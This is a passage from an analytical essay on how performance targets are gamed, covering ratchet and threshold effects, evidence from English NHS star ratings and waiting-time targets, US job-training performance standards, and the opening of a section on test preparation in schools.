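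Evidence from working managers is less favourable to the theory. *The Ratchet Effect*, a study based on nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, found strong evidence that firms raise targets after good performance, but managers who had done well considered their next target easier. That can happen when a manager's prospects improve by more than the target rises. A salesman who has won a large new customer, for example, may find a target 5 per cent higher easier to meet. The study rejected the ratchet hypothesis for these firms, and the finding was more pronounced where long-term commitments were more credible. A rising target alone is therefore poor evidence that anyone is holding back, and Nove's 105 per cent looks more like a product of particular conditions than a general law of targets.

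### Why curing one effect worsens another

Bevan and Hood observe that attempts to limit the threshold effect tend to strengthen the ratchet effect, and vice versa. Suppose three job centres could place 80, 105 and 140 clients a month, and the ministry sets a target of 100 for each. The strongest centre can drop to 100 without penalty. The weakest cannot reach 100 and may stop trying. But no centre has to worry that a good month will raise its target.

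The ministry might restore the pressure on the strongest centre by basing each centre's target on its own past results. A centre that placed 140 clients last year would then have to place 140 again. Once its manager understands the rule, she will regret having shown what her staff could do, and the manager of a newly opened centre will be careful not to reveal as much. To set a target that fits the centre but doesn't depend on its past results, the ministry needs good information from elsewhere, which Smith's proposed benchmarks were meant to supply.

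The ministry could also drop the target and pay every centre the same amount for each placement. That would remove the threshold, and the ratchet too if the rate never changed. It would be expensive, because the ministry would pay the strongest centre for many placements that result more from a booming local economy than from its staff's work. It also wouldn't reduce output distortion, since advisers would still earn nothing for unmeasured work.

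### Letting a part stand for the whole

Bevan and Hood argue that governing by targets relies on two assumptions. The one about measurement, which they name after synecdoche, is that a part can stand for the whole. They separate the work a government treats as a priority from everything else, then divide the priority work by how well it can be measured. From earlier writers on performance indicators, they borrow the terms "dials" for measures that can be read directly and "tin openers" for those that only show where to start asking questions.

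| Part of the work | What the controller has | Example from a job centre |
|---|---|---|
| Priority work, well measured | Dials | Placements that employers confirm |
| Priority work, poorly measured | Tin openers | Share of clients who are unemployed again within six months |
| Priority work, not measured | No usable data | Whether a client would have found the job alone |
| Work outside the priorities | No target | Advice to people who already have a job |

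A government that relies on targets assumes that it can safely ignore the last two rows, and that either the dials alone or the dials and tin openers together are enough. Adding the tin openers covers more of the work but introduces errors. For example, many clients of a centre in a seaside town may return every autumn because the hotels have closed, however good the centre's advice was. In English health care, waiting times looked like a dial, and hospitals' crude death rates were at best a tin opener. In Soviet industry, quality remained among the things nobody measured.

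Bevan and Hood cite Holmstrom and Milgrom's model as showing that neither a few good measures nor many poor ones will prevent gaming from causing significant distortion, although nobody in that model is dishonest.

### Four types of provider

The other assumption is that gaming stays acceptably low. The level of gaming depends on motive as well as opportunity, so Bevan and Hood divide the people and organisations that provide a service into four types.

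- "Saints" have such a strong sense of public service that they report their own failings, even if they do not share all the government's goals. St George's, a London hospital trust, twice drew attention to bad runs of results in its heart and lung transplants and suspended the work itself.
- "Honest triers" broadly share the government's goals. They do not volunteer their failures, but they do not manipulate the figures. In the 1990s the Bristol Royal Infirmary made no attempt to hide very high death rates among children having heart surgery.
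- "Reactive gamers" also broadly share the goals, but game the targets when they have a reason and an opportunity. Family doctors had a target of seeing patients within 48 hours, and a voter told Tony Blair in 2005 that many patients therefore could not book any further ahead.
- "Rational maniacs" do not share the goals and manipulate data to conceal what they are doing. The example is Harold Shipman, a family doctor who killed at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998, and who seems to have stopped when he thought he was under suspicion.

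On this account, a target system is safe if saints and honest triers make up a substantial share of providers and targets do not turn many of them into gamers. Otherwise, the good measures must cover so much of the priority work that gaming does little harm. Bevan and Hood doubt that the mix of providers will stay stable, because honest providers see gamers collecting the rewards, learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage, and begin to game as well. Bevan and Hood compare this to Gresham's law, by which bad money drives out good. Berliner thought many Soviet managers had given planners the accurate information they needed during "heroic periods", but he regarded those periods as exceptional.

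The types do not divide providers very well. Shipman was hiding murders from the authorities, not trying to reach a target, and Bevan and Hood acknowledge that his crimes would not have damaged the official rating of the organisation concerned. The Bristol case shows that honest triers can have terrible results. More seriously, Bevan and Hood say that saints and honest triers will not game, yet their definition of gaming includes letting performance fall where no target applies. Austin's honest adviser does this when she stops looking for vacancies so that she can hold more interviews. Output distortion could therefore be widespread in a service with no reactive gamers.

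### Four situations behind a met target

A controller who does not know how many providers belong to each type cannot tell what a successful report means. Bevan and Hood list four situations that look the same from the centre when an organisation reports that it has met its targets:

1. All is well, and performance is what the controllers would wish in measured and unmeasured work alike.
2. The measured work is as good as it looks, but at the expense of unacceptably poor work where nobody is measuring.
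3. The measured performance looks fine, but what people did to achieve it is at odds with the purpose of the target. Bevan and Hood call this "hitting the target and missing the point".
4. The organisation missed the target and concealed this, either by exploiting an ambiguous definition or by inventing data.

Different checks would expose invented data and neglected work. An auditor who compares the records with what happened could discover invented data, but would find nothing wrong in the records of a job centre that had honestly held its forty hurried interviews per adviser. To discover neglected work, someone has to look at work that no indicator measures, probably by visiting.

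The factory director who made 105 units when he could have made 120 does not fit any of the four descriptions well. His figures are accurate, he has neglected nothing else, and the units he made are as good as any others. But the planners wanted the 15 units he did not make. The descriptions suit output distortion and false reporting better than ratchet and threshold effects, in which the lost performance goes unseen because it never took place.

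Bevan and Hood also use "output distortion" in two senses. They define it as neglect of unmeasured work, but later also apply it to ambulance response times that staff had apparently altered after the event. In Smith's terms, altering the times is misrepresentation, because it changes the record but not how long the patient waited.

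## What English health targets did: evidence of improvement and of gaming

The effects of targets are easier to test in English health care than in Soviet industry, where every factory had targets and there were none without them for comparison. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had health services much like England's, but in the early 2000s none of them adopted the system that Bevan and Hood called "targets and terror".

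Star ratings were the main part of that system. From 2001 to 2005 the government published a yearly score of zero to three stars for England's NHS trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, ambulances and other local services. The score combined about 50 kinds of target, including a few "key targets". Managers of low-scoring trusts could lose their jobs, while high-scoring trusts gained more freedom from central control and could keep certain surpluses.

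Because the star rating combined several measures, a trust could earn all three stars while one of its clinical services was very poor. Bevan and Hood cite research that found no relation between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its adult critical care.

### The reported gains

In 2002, 23 per cent of patients in English accident and emergency departments spent more than four hours there. Between April and June 2004 only 5.3 per cent did, although more people were using the departments. The National Audit Office, which audits central government spending, also found evidence that the shorter stays had made patients more satisfied.

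From 1996, ambulance services had a target of reaching 75 per cent of immediately life-threatening emergencies (Category A calls) within eight minutes. In 1999–2000 some reached only 40 per cent. The government made this a key target for the star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst service reported nearly 70 per cent. The target had not changed, so the ratings and the penalties attached to them probably caused the rise.

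The longest waits for non-emergency hospital treatment also fell. In 2000 ministers announced that the maximum wait for admission would come down in steps, from 18 months in March 2001 to six months in December 2005. By March 2003, when the limit was 12 months, English hospitals reported virtually nobody waiting longer. The share waiting more than 12 months was 10 per cent in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland.

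Lewis and Appleby (2006), in *Can the English NHS meet the 18-week waiting list target?*, date the sustained decline in the numbers waiting from 1999, two years before the first star ratings, so the ratings cannot explain all of the decline.

The Scottish figure also depends on which patients are counted. Scottish hospitals gave an exception code to some patients, such as those who had put off their treatment or whose condition doctors considered a low priority, and the published statistics left these patients out. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007) report in *Did ‘targets and terror’ Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* that just under 109,000 people were waiting in Scotland in December 2002, and that 28 per cent of them had a code. Without the coded patients, almost nobody in Scotland waited more than 12 months. The 10 per cent figure presumably includes them. Scotland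 therefore appeared to meet its own 12-month guarantee, but would have missed it under English counting rules.

### Altered times, trolleys and waiting lists

The evidence of gaming is patchier, because nobody systematically checked the data trusts reported about themselves. Most of the evidence came from particular inquiries. According to LSE's *Using targets and incentives to improve the quality of public services*, Bevan led the health regulator's work on star ratings from 2000 to 2003 and learned from colleagues there that hospitals and ambulance services were gaming the ratings.

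When an ambulance service records its response times honestly, the number of calls it reaches in each successive minute should tail off fairly smoothly. Some services had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that staff changed times between eight and nine minutes to less than eight. Faster driving would probably have spread the gains over several minutes. The regulator found evidence of such "corrections" to recorded times in a third of ambulance trusts.

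The spike does not show how much of the overall improvement was false. A service could hardly go from 40 per cent to 70 by shortening the recorded times of calls that had taken eight and a half minutes, unless a very large share of its calls fell in that one minute. But services had other ways to improve the figure. The rules left it unclear when the clock started, and the share of emergency calls that services graded as Category A ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50. Some patients in urgent need had to wait behind less serious cases that had been graded higher. There were also strong allegations that some services had moved depots from the countryside into towns to reach more people quickly.

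In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96 per cent of emergency department patients had spent less than four hours there, but only 77 per cent of patients in a national survey said they had. This gap does not prove that anyone falsified a record, because patients may misjudge how long they were there or start counting earlier than the hospital does.

The trend is more informative, since memory errors should affect each survey in much the same way. The share of surveyed patients who reported a stay of under four hours rose by 8 points in two years, from 69 to 77 per cent. The official figure rose by about 19 points from 77 per cent in 2002. The periods do not match exactly, but on this rough comparison patients reported a real improvement less than half as large as the official one.

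Surveys by the British Medical Association suggest this was partly because hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring their performance. Patients did get treated sooner, but the improvement may have lasted only as long as the extra staff stayed.

Other tactics did nothing for patients. Some hospitals kept people waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which left fewer ambulances free for new emergencies. A separate target required hospitals to find a bed for emergency patients within 12 hours, and one response was to put trolleys in hallways and call them beds. Inspectors reported this at a single trust, so it certainly happened, but we can't tell from their report how common it was.

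In 2001 the National Audit Office reported that nine trusts had also improperly altered their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patients' records. In some cases junior staff had followed an incorrect procedure, but others looked like deliberate manipulation. Three of the nine had been doing it for about three years or more, so the practice began before the star ratings. In 2002 the Audit Commission, another public auditor, made spot checks at 41 trusts. It found reporting errors at 19 but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three, which suggests that most of the errors were unintentional.

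The worst documented harm occurred at a major hospital that met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. This involved no false records. The hospital's incident forms showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years because of the cancellations and delays, and the true number is probably higher. Because the forms record individual patients, they are much better evidence of cause and effect than a spike in a graph. But they come from one hospital, and they can't show whether English patients as a whole gained or lost from the targets.

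Bevan and Hood estimated from such studies that between 7 and 33 per cent of organisations were gaming. The range combines different kinds of NHS trust and different kinds of manipulation, so it is only a rough guide. They concluded that nobody knew how much of the improvement was genuine, or to what extent declines in performance elsewhere had offset it.

### England compared with Scotland

Propper and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the targets from everything else that was changing. They calculated

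effect = (England after − England before) − (Scotland after − Scotland before).

This removes any trend that the two countries shared, such as better surgical techniques. It gives the right answer only if waits in England and Scotland would otherwise have moved in parallel. The researchers found no significant difference between the two countries' trends before 1999, when Scotland gained control of its health policy. The table shows how much more the share of long waits fell in England.

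| Patients who had waited | Extra fall in England, in percentage points | Fall relative to the 1997 level |
|---|---|---|
| More than 6 months | 6 | About 20% |
| More than 9 months | 4 | About 35% |
| More than 12 months | 2 to 3 | About 60% |

These estimates leave out the Scottish patients with exception codes. Including them makes the English advantage larger. Allowing for each country's health spending or staff numbers reduces the advantage but does not eliminate it. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) made a similar comparison between England and Wales, where the main difference after 2001 was what happened to hospitals that failed. It also found that the English regime reduced waits.

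In a second paper, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2008), Propper, Sutton and colleagues looked at how hospitals had achieved this. The average wait fell by 13 days relative to Scotland, and the wait that only one patient in ten exceeded fell by 55 days. The shortest waits became about a day longer. Hospitals admitted 11 per cent more non-emergency patients without reducing emergency admissions or sending patients home sooner.

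Patients also did not pile up just below the limit, contrary to what the threshold effect would predict. This is probably because the limit kept falling. A hospital that let patients wait just under 15 months one year would have had a crisis the next, when the limit dropped to 12. Managers had no reason to worry about the ratchet effect either, because ministers had fixed the reductions in the limit in advance, and they were the same for every hospital.

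The researchers also found that the share of patients who died within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points more in England than in Scotland, against an average of 1.7 per cent. For emergency heart attack patients, the extra fall was 2.1 points, against an average of 15.8 per cent. But among hospitals within England, they found no link between how much pressure the targets put on a hospital and its death rates. The study is therefore good evidence that the targets did not raise deaths among treated patients, but much weaker evidence that the targets saved lives.

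The comparison within England did find signs of manipulation. The targets covered only patients on the "active" list. A hospital could suspend patients who were unfit or unavailable for treatment, which stopped the count of their waiting time, or remove patients from the list altogether. Both steps can be legitimate, since some patients die, recover or go elsewhere, but hospitals used them more when more of their patients were about to exceed the limit. Propper and colleagues estimate that a hospital under heavy pressure admitted about 400 more patients per quarter than one under light pressure, and also removed about 180 more and suspended about 70 more.

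Hospital discharge records support the same conclusion. They count the whole time from the decision to admit a patient, including any period of suspension, and they show a less clear fall in English waits than the official lists do.

Propper and colleagues concluded that this was probably not harmful gaming. They thought hospitals were either managing their lists better or gaming them on too small a scale to affect patients' outcomes overall. They acknowledged that their death rates cover only patients whom hospitals treated, and someone removed from a list may never have been treated in hospital. The measures are therefore least informative about the patients whom manipulation was most likely to harm.

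It is also unclear whether hospitals treated people close to the limit ahead of people in greater need, as many doctors believed. The study found no rise in complications that would suggest this. But the share of very urgent patients admitted within two weeks was already diverging between England and Scotland before the targets, so comparing that share between the two countries cannot settle the question.

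### Why other studies reach different verdicts

Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, examined the four-hour target at all 155 English hospital trusts between 2003 and 2006. They looked for effort substitution (neglecting unmeasured work) and gaming (making measured performance look better than it was). They found large improvements in waiting times and no evidence of any of the distortions critics had predicted for this target.

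A study by Elkomy and Cookson (2018) is less favourable. It found that hospitals with shorter average waits had more patients readmitted within 28 days, according to *You Don’t Always Get What You Want*, a summary from OHE, the health economics research body that Cookson later directed. The suggested explanation is that hospitals with few spare beds discharged patients too early to make room for new ones. The study also found that shorter waits were associated with larger patient-reported health gains.

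The readmission result is weaker evidence about star ratings than it may seem. The study covered 161 trusts from 2010–11 onwards, years after the ratings had ended, with only two years of readmission data and no comparison country. Hospitals with short waits may differ from others in ways that affect readmissions, such as the kinds of operation they perform. Hospitals whose patients rated their wait more favourably also had fewer readmissions, which is hard to reconcile with a simple trade-off between speed and quality. Propper and colleagues tested the early-discharge idea more directly for the star-rating years and found no change in how long patients stayed.

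Some of the disagreement comes from what each study could detect. English hospitals had more than six million non-emergency admissions a year, and the 25 people who lost their sight were waiting for outpatient appointments. Their injuries could not have shown up in national death rates or in a study of emergency departments. Bevan and Hood collected cases like these, which prove that harm occurred but not that it outweighed the benefits. Propper's team measured the net effect on treated patients and could easily have missed serious harm to small groups.

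The definitions of gaming also differ. A hospital that brings in extra staff for the week in which the government checks it is gaming under Bevan and Hood's definition, but arguably not under Kelman and Friedman's, because patients really do wait less that week. Propper and colleagues went further and hesitated to call even removals from the waiting list gaming unless patients were worse off as a result.

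The targets very likely shortened long waits by more than false reporting can explain. A minority of trusts altered or manipulated their records, and some patients came to serious harm. The evidence is too limited to judge firmly whether patients not covered by the targets were harmed.

### Later targets and the proposed remedies

By 2005 the Scottish and Welsh governments had decided to follow England's approach to waiting times, and LSE reports that waits then fell there too. LSE wrote its account to show the influence of its own research, so it has some interest in reporting success, though it relies here on a report from the King's Fund, a health think tank. In England the maximum wait for non-emergency hospital care fell to 18 weeks in 2008.

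The four-hour target also outlived the star ratings. The government lowered the required share of patients to 95 per cent in November 2010, and Australia and New Zealand adopted similar targets. VoxEU describes an obvious spike in waits of just under four hours across major English hospitals in 2011–12 and 2012–13. The limit on waits for hospital admission had fallen every year, but the emergency department limit stayed at four hours, so staff could keep finishing just inside it. Those finishes may have been real, and this spike is weaker evidence of false records than the one for ambulances, because doctors and nurses can speed up a decision as four hours approaches.

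Bevan came to think that strong incentives can work where a target accurately measures something important and gaming is a secondary problem. LSE gives hospital waits and ambulance response times as examples, and says targets are more likely to do damage in policing. The ambulance example is surprising, given how many services had "corrected" their response times. Presumably it was chosen because an auditor can check when an ambulance arrived, whereas nobody can judge the quality of policing from a record.

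Bevan and Hood did not want to abolish targets, because they thought the alternatives also had serious problems. They proposed three changes to make gaming harder.

Under less predictable monitoring, the government would publish how it had assessed trusts only afterwards. Bevan and Hood compare this to speed cameras: drivers may know where the cameras are, but not which ones are working or exactly what speed will set them off. If hospitals had not known when the government would count their emergency patients, they could not have brought in extra staff just for the count. However, Propper and colleagues suggest that waits fell partly because hospitals knew the limits years ahead and could reorganise for them. A government could keep both advantages by announcing the target early and keeping the timing of its checks secret. Bevan and Hood give no example of the NHS trying this.

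They wanted **regular audits of the data** by a body similar to the "Office of Performance Data" that Behn had proposed. The spot checks of 2002, a small trial of the idea, uncovered deliberate misreporting but were too limited to show whether regular audits would deter it. An audit would also have missed the harm at the eye clinic, where the records for new patients could have been accurate.

**Inspection in person, including random visits.** Much of the evidence about ambulance services came from the regulator's inspections. Bevan and Hood also cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where a member of staff gives the inspectors a useful tip at almost every inspection. Bevan and Hood thought a visit might have exposed the high death rates in children's heart surgery at Bristol, because staff there were distressed by what was happening.

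They used the case of Harold Shipman, the family doctor who murdered his patients, to explain why statistics alone would not be enough. An analysis of past deaths would have identified him in 1988. But if he had known that officials were monitoring deaths against a published threshold, he would probably have kept below it, while the system cast suspicion on innocent doctors.

By 2005 the government was moving away from audits and visits. It planned to replace star ratings with a system that still emphasised targets but relied on trusts' self-assessments and on analysis of data officials already held. It also moved responsibility for auditing the quality of NHS data from the Audit Commission to the health regulator, which had no staff based in the trusts.

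## Choosing whom to count and when: US job-training standards

Some English hospitals shortened their reported waits by taking patients off the list. American job-training centres had more freedom, because they could choose which applicants to train and, within limits, when to record each trainee's result. The consequences are also easier to judge, because a randomised study of their programme measured the training's effects.

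Congress set up the programme in 1982 with the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA). More than 620 local centres offered disadvantaged people classroom training, subsidised jobs with private firms and help with job search. The Department of Labor judged each centre mainly by the share of trainees in work on the day they officially left, and by the average wage of those who had jobs. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002) report in *The Performance of Performance Standards* that a centre that beat its standards could add as much as 20 to 30 per cent to its regular budget. It could spend this extra money more freely than its regular budget, though not on staff bonuses.

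Congress wanted trainees to earn more over their working lives than they would have earned otherwise. Measuring that requires following them for years and estimating what they would have earned without training. *Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003) reports that the randomised study covered only 16 centres, yet took seven years and by one estimate cost over $21 million. Whether trainees had a job when they left was cheap to record, and the data were available at once.

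### Outcome and effect

The difficulty with the cheap measure shows up in a simple sum:

measured outcome = outcome without training + effect of training.

The department paid for the left-hand side of the equation, but Congress wanted the last term. Suppose a centre has two kinds of applicant, people who recently lost an office job and people who have not worked for three years. The figures are invented.

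| Applicant | Chance of a job without training | Effect of training | Measured chance of a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recently employed | 70% | +5 points | 75% |
| Long out of work | 20% | +30 points | 50% |

If the centre trains 100 people of the first kind, it can expect to report 75 in work, five of whom owe their jobs to the training. If it trains 100 of the second kind, it will report about 50 in work, 30 of whom owe their jobs to the training. Under a standard of 64 per cent, only the first choice earns the award, although the second helps six times as many people into work.

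Cream-skimming means choosing clients who will score well anyway over those who would benefit most. Heckman and colleagues instead define it as choosing people by their expected measured outcome, and leave open whether it does harm. If training helped everyone equally, a centre could take the applicants likely to score best without reducing the total benefit, and if training helped the recently employed most, cream-skimming would increase the total. Congress had asked centres to serve people who could benefit from training and those most in need of it, who might be different people.

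### Who chose the trainees?

People choose whether to apply for training, so trainees can be more employable than other eligible people even without cream-skimming by staff. Anderson, Burkhauser and Raymond (1993) studied the programme in Tennessee. Their model predicted that the share of trainees placed in jobs would fall from 70.7 to 61.6 per cent if eligible people took part at random, as Heckman and colleagues report. The nine-point difference reflects the choices of both staff and applicants.

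Heckman and Smith (1995) tried to separate cream-skimming from other reasons people were missing from the programme by dividing entry into stages. People with fewer than ten years of schooling were often missing because they had never heard of the programme, which staff could influence only indirectly. Staff had most influence over the final stage, enrolment. Black applicants, people who had not finished high school, people from poorer families and those without recent work were less likely to enrol even after a centre had accepted them. This looks more like cream-skimming, although accepted applicants can also drop out for their own reasons.

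*What Do Bureaucrats Do?* (Heckman, Smith and Taber, 1996) found the opposite pattern in Corpus Christi, Texas. It examined the step from application to acceptance, which depends largely on case workers, and used data from the randomised study to predict each applicant's earnings over the next 18 months and lifetime gain from training. Case workers tended to accept applicants with low predicted earnings, against the centre's financial interest, apparently because they wanted to help the worst off. They only weakly favoured applicants with large predicted gains.

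Corpus Christi was one of more than 600 centres, so its case workers may not have been typical. They might also have accepted even more disadvantaged applicants without the standards. Still, an incentive to cream-skim evidently does not guarantee that staff will do it, particularly when the award goes to the centre and does not affect the case worker's own pay.

### Did good results mean that training had worked?

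The National JTPA Study randomly assigned people whom the 16 centres had already accepted either to a group that could enter the programme or to one that was barred from it for 18 months. Researchers surveyed people in both groups after about 18 months, and some of them again after about 30.

Random assignment shows training's average effect on a group but not its effect on any one person. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, therefore divided adults into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, schooling, recent work and training centre. For each group they estimated the effect of training and the average result on each performance measure. If the standards rewarded the right thing, the groups with the best measured results should have gained the most from training.

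The table shows how the estimated effect on earnings over 30 months changed as a group's measured result rose.

| Rise in the group's measured result | Women: change in effect | Variation explained | Men: change in effect | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 in hourly wage on leaving | −$1,730 | 4.3% | −$1,406 | 1.7% |
| $1 in weekly earnings 13 weeks later | −$12 | 0.3% | −$21 | 1.0% |
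| 10 points in employment rate on leaving | −$207 | 0.7% | +$367 | 1.0% |
| 10 points in employment rate 13 weeks later | −$187 | 0.2% | +$1,872 | 8.1% |

Groups of women whose hourly wage on leaving was one dollar higher gained an estimated $1,730 less from their training. Most of these estimates could be due to chance. The $1,872 for men is the only one close to conventional statistical significance, and it is also the only real support in the table for the standards. Heckman and colleagues ran 32 such regressions, covering earnings and employment over both periods, and no measure explained more than 12.5 per cent of the variation between groups.

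Part of the weakness comes from imprecise estimates of the training's effects. Among women who had finished exactly 12 years of schooling, for example, the estimated gain over 18 months was $460, with a standard error of $470. With estimates this uncertain, even a good measure would explain little of the variation in them. The safest conclusion is that the study gave the department no grounds for treating a good score as a sign of effective training.

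Four of the six comparable studies that Heckman and colleagues reviewed reached much the same result. A randomised evaluation of the Job Corps, another federal training programme, compared centres that had ranked in the top third nationally for three years running with centres that had ranked in the bottom third over the same period. It found no systematic difference in how much they helped their trainees. The most favourable study concerned a programme that trained welfare recipients as home health aides. It gave similar people the same preparation for one occupation, so differences in who they were and what they learned were less likely to distort the comparison.

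### Why cream-skimming mattered less than critics feared

The same data suggest that choosing likely earners had little effect on the total benefit. For this analysis, Heckman and colleagues assumed that training did not change how people ranked by earnings, so a woman in the middle of the trained group would also have been in the middle without training. On that assumption, training did nothing for the lowest-earning fifth of women, who earned nothing with or without it. It added a fairly constant $800 or so over 18 months for women from there up to the 90th percentile, and somewhat more for those above. The results for men were less precise but gave no clearer sign that the choice mattered.

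Real applicants therefore differed less in what they gained than the two in the invented example. A centre that took a likely earner over a less likely one would usually have lost little total benefit, while one that served only the bottom fifth would have lost a good deal. Heckman and colleagues conclude that people who oppose cream-skimming must do so on grounds of fairness. That seems reasonable for the choice of trainees, although the assumption about rankings is strong and nobody can check it directly.

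Standards might have done more damage through the choice of training. Heckman and colleagues illustrate this with two groups and two services:

| Service | Group A: benefit | Group A: score | Group B: benefit | Group B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom training | 100 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Help with job search | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Staff who wanted the greatest benefit would send A to the classroom and help B look for work, for a total benefit of 140. Staff who wanted the best scores would help both groups look for work, for a total of 80. A researcher who later compared the two groups would find the same score and the same benefit in each, and could not tell from the comparison that the total benefit could have been 60 higher.

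The regressions could also miss an improvement. If standards made staff work harder and every trainee gained an extra $100, the comparison between groups would not change. The study gives good reason to distrust the measures, but it does not show whether they made the programme as a whole better or worse.

### Choosing the day a trainee left

Training had no fixed end, since a trainee could take one course, then another, then get help with her job search. Staff had to decide when to close her case. Under the law before JTPA, they sometimes put this off almost indefinitely, and the department found people still listed as participants two or three years after their last contact with a programme. Since only closed cases counted, an unemployed trainee whose case stayed open did not lower the programme's measured performance.

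JTPA therefore required centres to close a case once 90 days had passed without any service. Courty and Marschke found that, on average, centres closed the case of a trainee with a job as soon as training ended, because she might lose the job if they waited. If she had no job, they kept the case open until she found one or the last permitted day arrived. If centres had recorded everyone's status on the day training finished, their employment rates would have been about 20 per cent lower on average. The jobs were real and the rules allowed the delay, so this was not misrepresentation in Smith's sense.

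The practice left centres with a stock of unemployed trainees at the end of each year, and they could count them in the old year or the new one. Suppose the standard is 64 per cent employment and a centre has closed 100 cases, with ten unemployed trainees still waiting. If 65 of the 100 had jobs, closing the other ten cases would cut the rate to 59 per cent and lose the award, so the centre should wait. If 80 had jobs, the rate would still be 73 per cent after closing all ten, and the centre could start the new year with an advantage. If only 50 had jobs, the centre would miss the standard either way, so it should close the ten cases in the old year too.

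Centres behaved roughly this way. At the end of the year, those far above or far below the standard closed unemployed trainees' cases sooner than those near it, a threshold effect in the timing of reports. This is strong evidence of manipulation, because trainees' needs would hardly depend on how close their centre was to its award.

In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, Courty and Marschke (2004) tested whether shifting dates was harmless bookkeeping and concluded that it damaged the programme's real goal. The centres that shifted dates most produced the smallest earnings gains per trainee. Their explanation is that staff spent time watching the caseload that they could have spent on training. The result fits that explanation, but poor management may account for some of the link, because a badly run centre might both train people poorly and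 depend more on timing.

In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke also proposed a way to detect such behaviour when staff hide it. Their test compares how closely a measure follows the true goal before and after the measure is rewarded. A drop suggests gaming, and they found evidence consistent with such a drop in a public organisation.

### Later measurement dates

In 1990 the department began to measure trainees' results over the three months after they left, instead of on the leaving date. It also dropped a measure of cost per trainee placed in work. Budgets were fixed, so the main way to improve that figure was to place more people quickly, and officials had come to believe that the measure discouraged longer training.

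The later measurement dates made timing harder but gave staff a new period to manage, the months before the measurement. Courty and Marschke surveyed managers at the centres in the randomised study, and nine of the eleven who answered this part said that case managers had begun to monitor people until the three months were up. Some centres offered childcare, transport or clothing allowances, and staff pressed employers to keep trainees until the third month. All the managers said that staff stopped contacting trainees after that. Childcare may well help someone keep a job, but centres probably offered help that ended on the measurement date partly to improve their measured results.

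The Workforce Investment Act of 1998 replaced JTPA but kept the basic structure of its performance system, according to Courty, Heinrich and colleagues (2011). Its measures included whether people were still in work six months after finding a job. The main measures under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014 are employment in the second and fourth quarters after a participant leaves the program, and median earnings in the second quarter.

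These fixed quarters remove most of the advantage of closing a case on the day someone finds a job, because she may have lost it by the time the quarter arrives. But the quarters are counted from the day she leaves the programme, so staff who can influence that day can still change which quarter is measured. One newer measure avoids this problem by recording progress in skills while people are still in the programme. Cabrera (2026), in *Program Year 2025 Close Out*, reminded providers in Idaho that everyone in training must achieve at least one such gain each year. However, a skill gain is an even earlier sign of success than a job, and the problem with JTPA's early measures was that they were poor indicators of later earnings.

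### Adjusting for client mix

The other repair was to adjust each centre's or state's standard according to whom it served. JTPA already did this with a statistical model, which lowered the standard for centres with weak local economies or harder-to-place clients. The 2014 law has a more elaborate version for states, which officials use when they negotiate targets and again after the year ends, when they know who took part.

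The U.S. Department of Labor (2024) lists how much each characteristic changes the prediction in its models for programme years 2024 and 2025. In one model of employment in the second quarter, the coefficient for disability is −0.224, so if the share of a state's participants with a disability rises from 5 to 15 per cent, the predicted employment rate falls by about 2.2 percentage points. The coefficient for the unemployment rate is −1.132, so a two-percentage-point rise in unemployment lowers the prediction by about 2.3 points.

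Adjusting the standards can remove a centre's reason to cream-skim without giving it a reason to choose the people who would benefit most. In the invented example, a perfect model would set a standard of 75 per cent for recently employed applicants and 50 per cent for those long out of work. The centre would just meet the standard with either group, so it would gain nothing by preferring one, although training helps the second group six times as much. The model predicts the measured outcome, which already includes the usual effect of training, so a centre gets credit only for doing better than other centres do with similar people.

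A government can also reward centres directly for taking disadvantaged applicants. Barnow and Smith, in a 2004 review, call this relatively straightforward because it requires only a record of who took part. This reward would help with fairness, but it still would not measure the effect of training.

A model also cannot adjust for anything missing from the records. A case worker who meets two applicants with identical forms may see that one is much keener to work, and can choose that applicant without changing the standard. The problem is more serious in heart surgery. New York adjusted the death rates it published, but surgeons and hospitals still had reason to avoid patients who looked riskier than their records suggested.

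David Dranove and colleagues (2003) compared older heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania, both of which published such report cards, with similar patients in other states. They found that providers had shifted bypass surgery towards healthier patients. Publication also improved the matching of patients to hospitals, but on balance costs rose and health outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients. Selection did more harm here than in job training because very ill patients may have much to gain from surgery even if their chance of survival with it is poor.

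An adjustment can also go wrong for purely technical reasons. The models for years before 2024 contained no measure of changing wages, and the department found that they regularly underestimated participants' later earnings. States could therefore beat the prediction simply because wages were rising. For the 2024 and 2025 models, the department added each state's average wage, which improved the predictions in its tests.

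Some of the remaining coefficients are hard to believe. In one model, the predicted employment rate falls slightly when a state serves more homeless people. Another model, for a different group of participants, has a coefficient of +0.547, so a state whose share of homeless participants rose by 10 percentage points would face a prediction about 5.5 points higher. The figure may come from a small number of unusual cases, but an official who took it at face value would give states a reason to turn homeless people away.

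## Higher test scores without more learning: typologies of test preparation

Schools have less room than job-training centres had to improve their figures by choosing whom to count and when, because nearly every pupil in a year group takes the test on a set day. Their problem is that a test covers only a small part of a subject. In 2018, Massachusetts used 42 scored questions to judge what a pupil had learned in maths by the end of tenth grade, and pupils had to pass this test to get a high school diploma.

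A test samples a subject as an opinion poll samples voters. A party that knew which thousand people would be polled could win them over and rise in the poll without gaining many votes. Test scores similarly mislead when teachers prepare pupils for the sample instead of the subject. E. F. Lindquist, who developed some of the best-known American school tests, warned of this in 1951, before Ridgway or Campbell wrote. He expected the wide use of a test to weaken the link between its scores and what pupils could do outside it, because the tested behaviour would become the aim of teaching.

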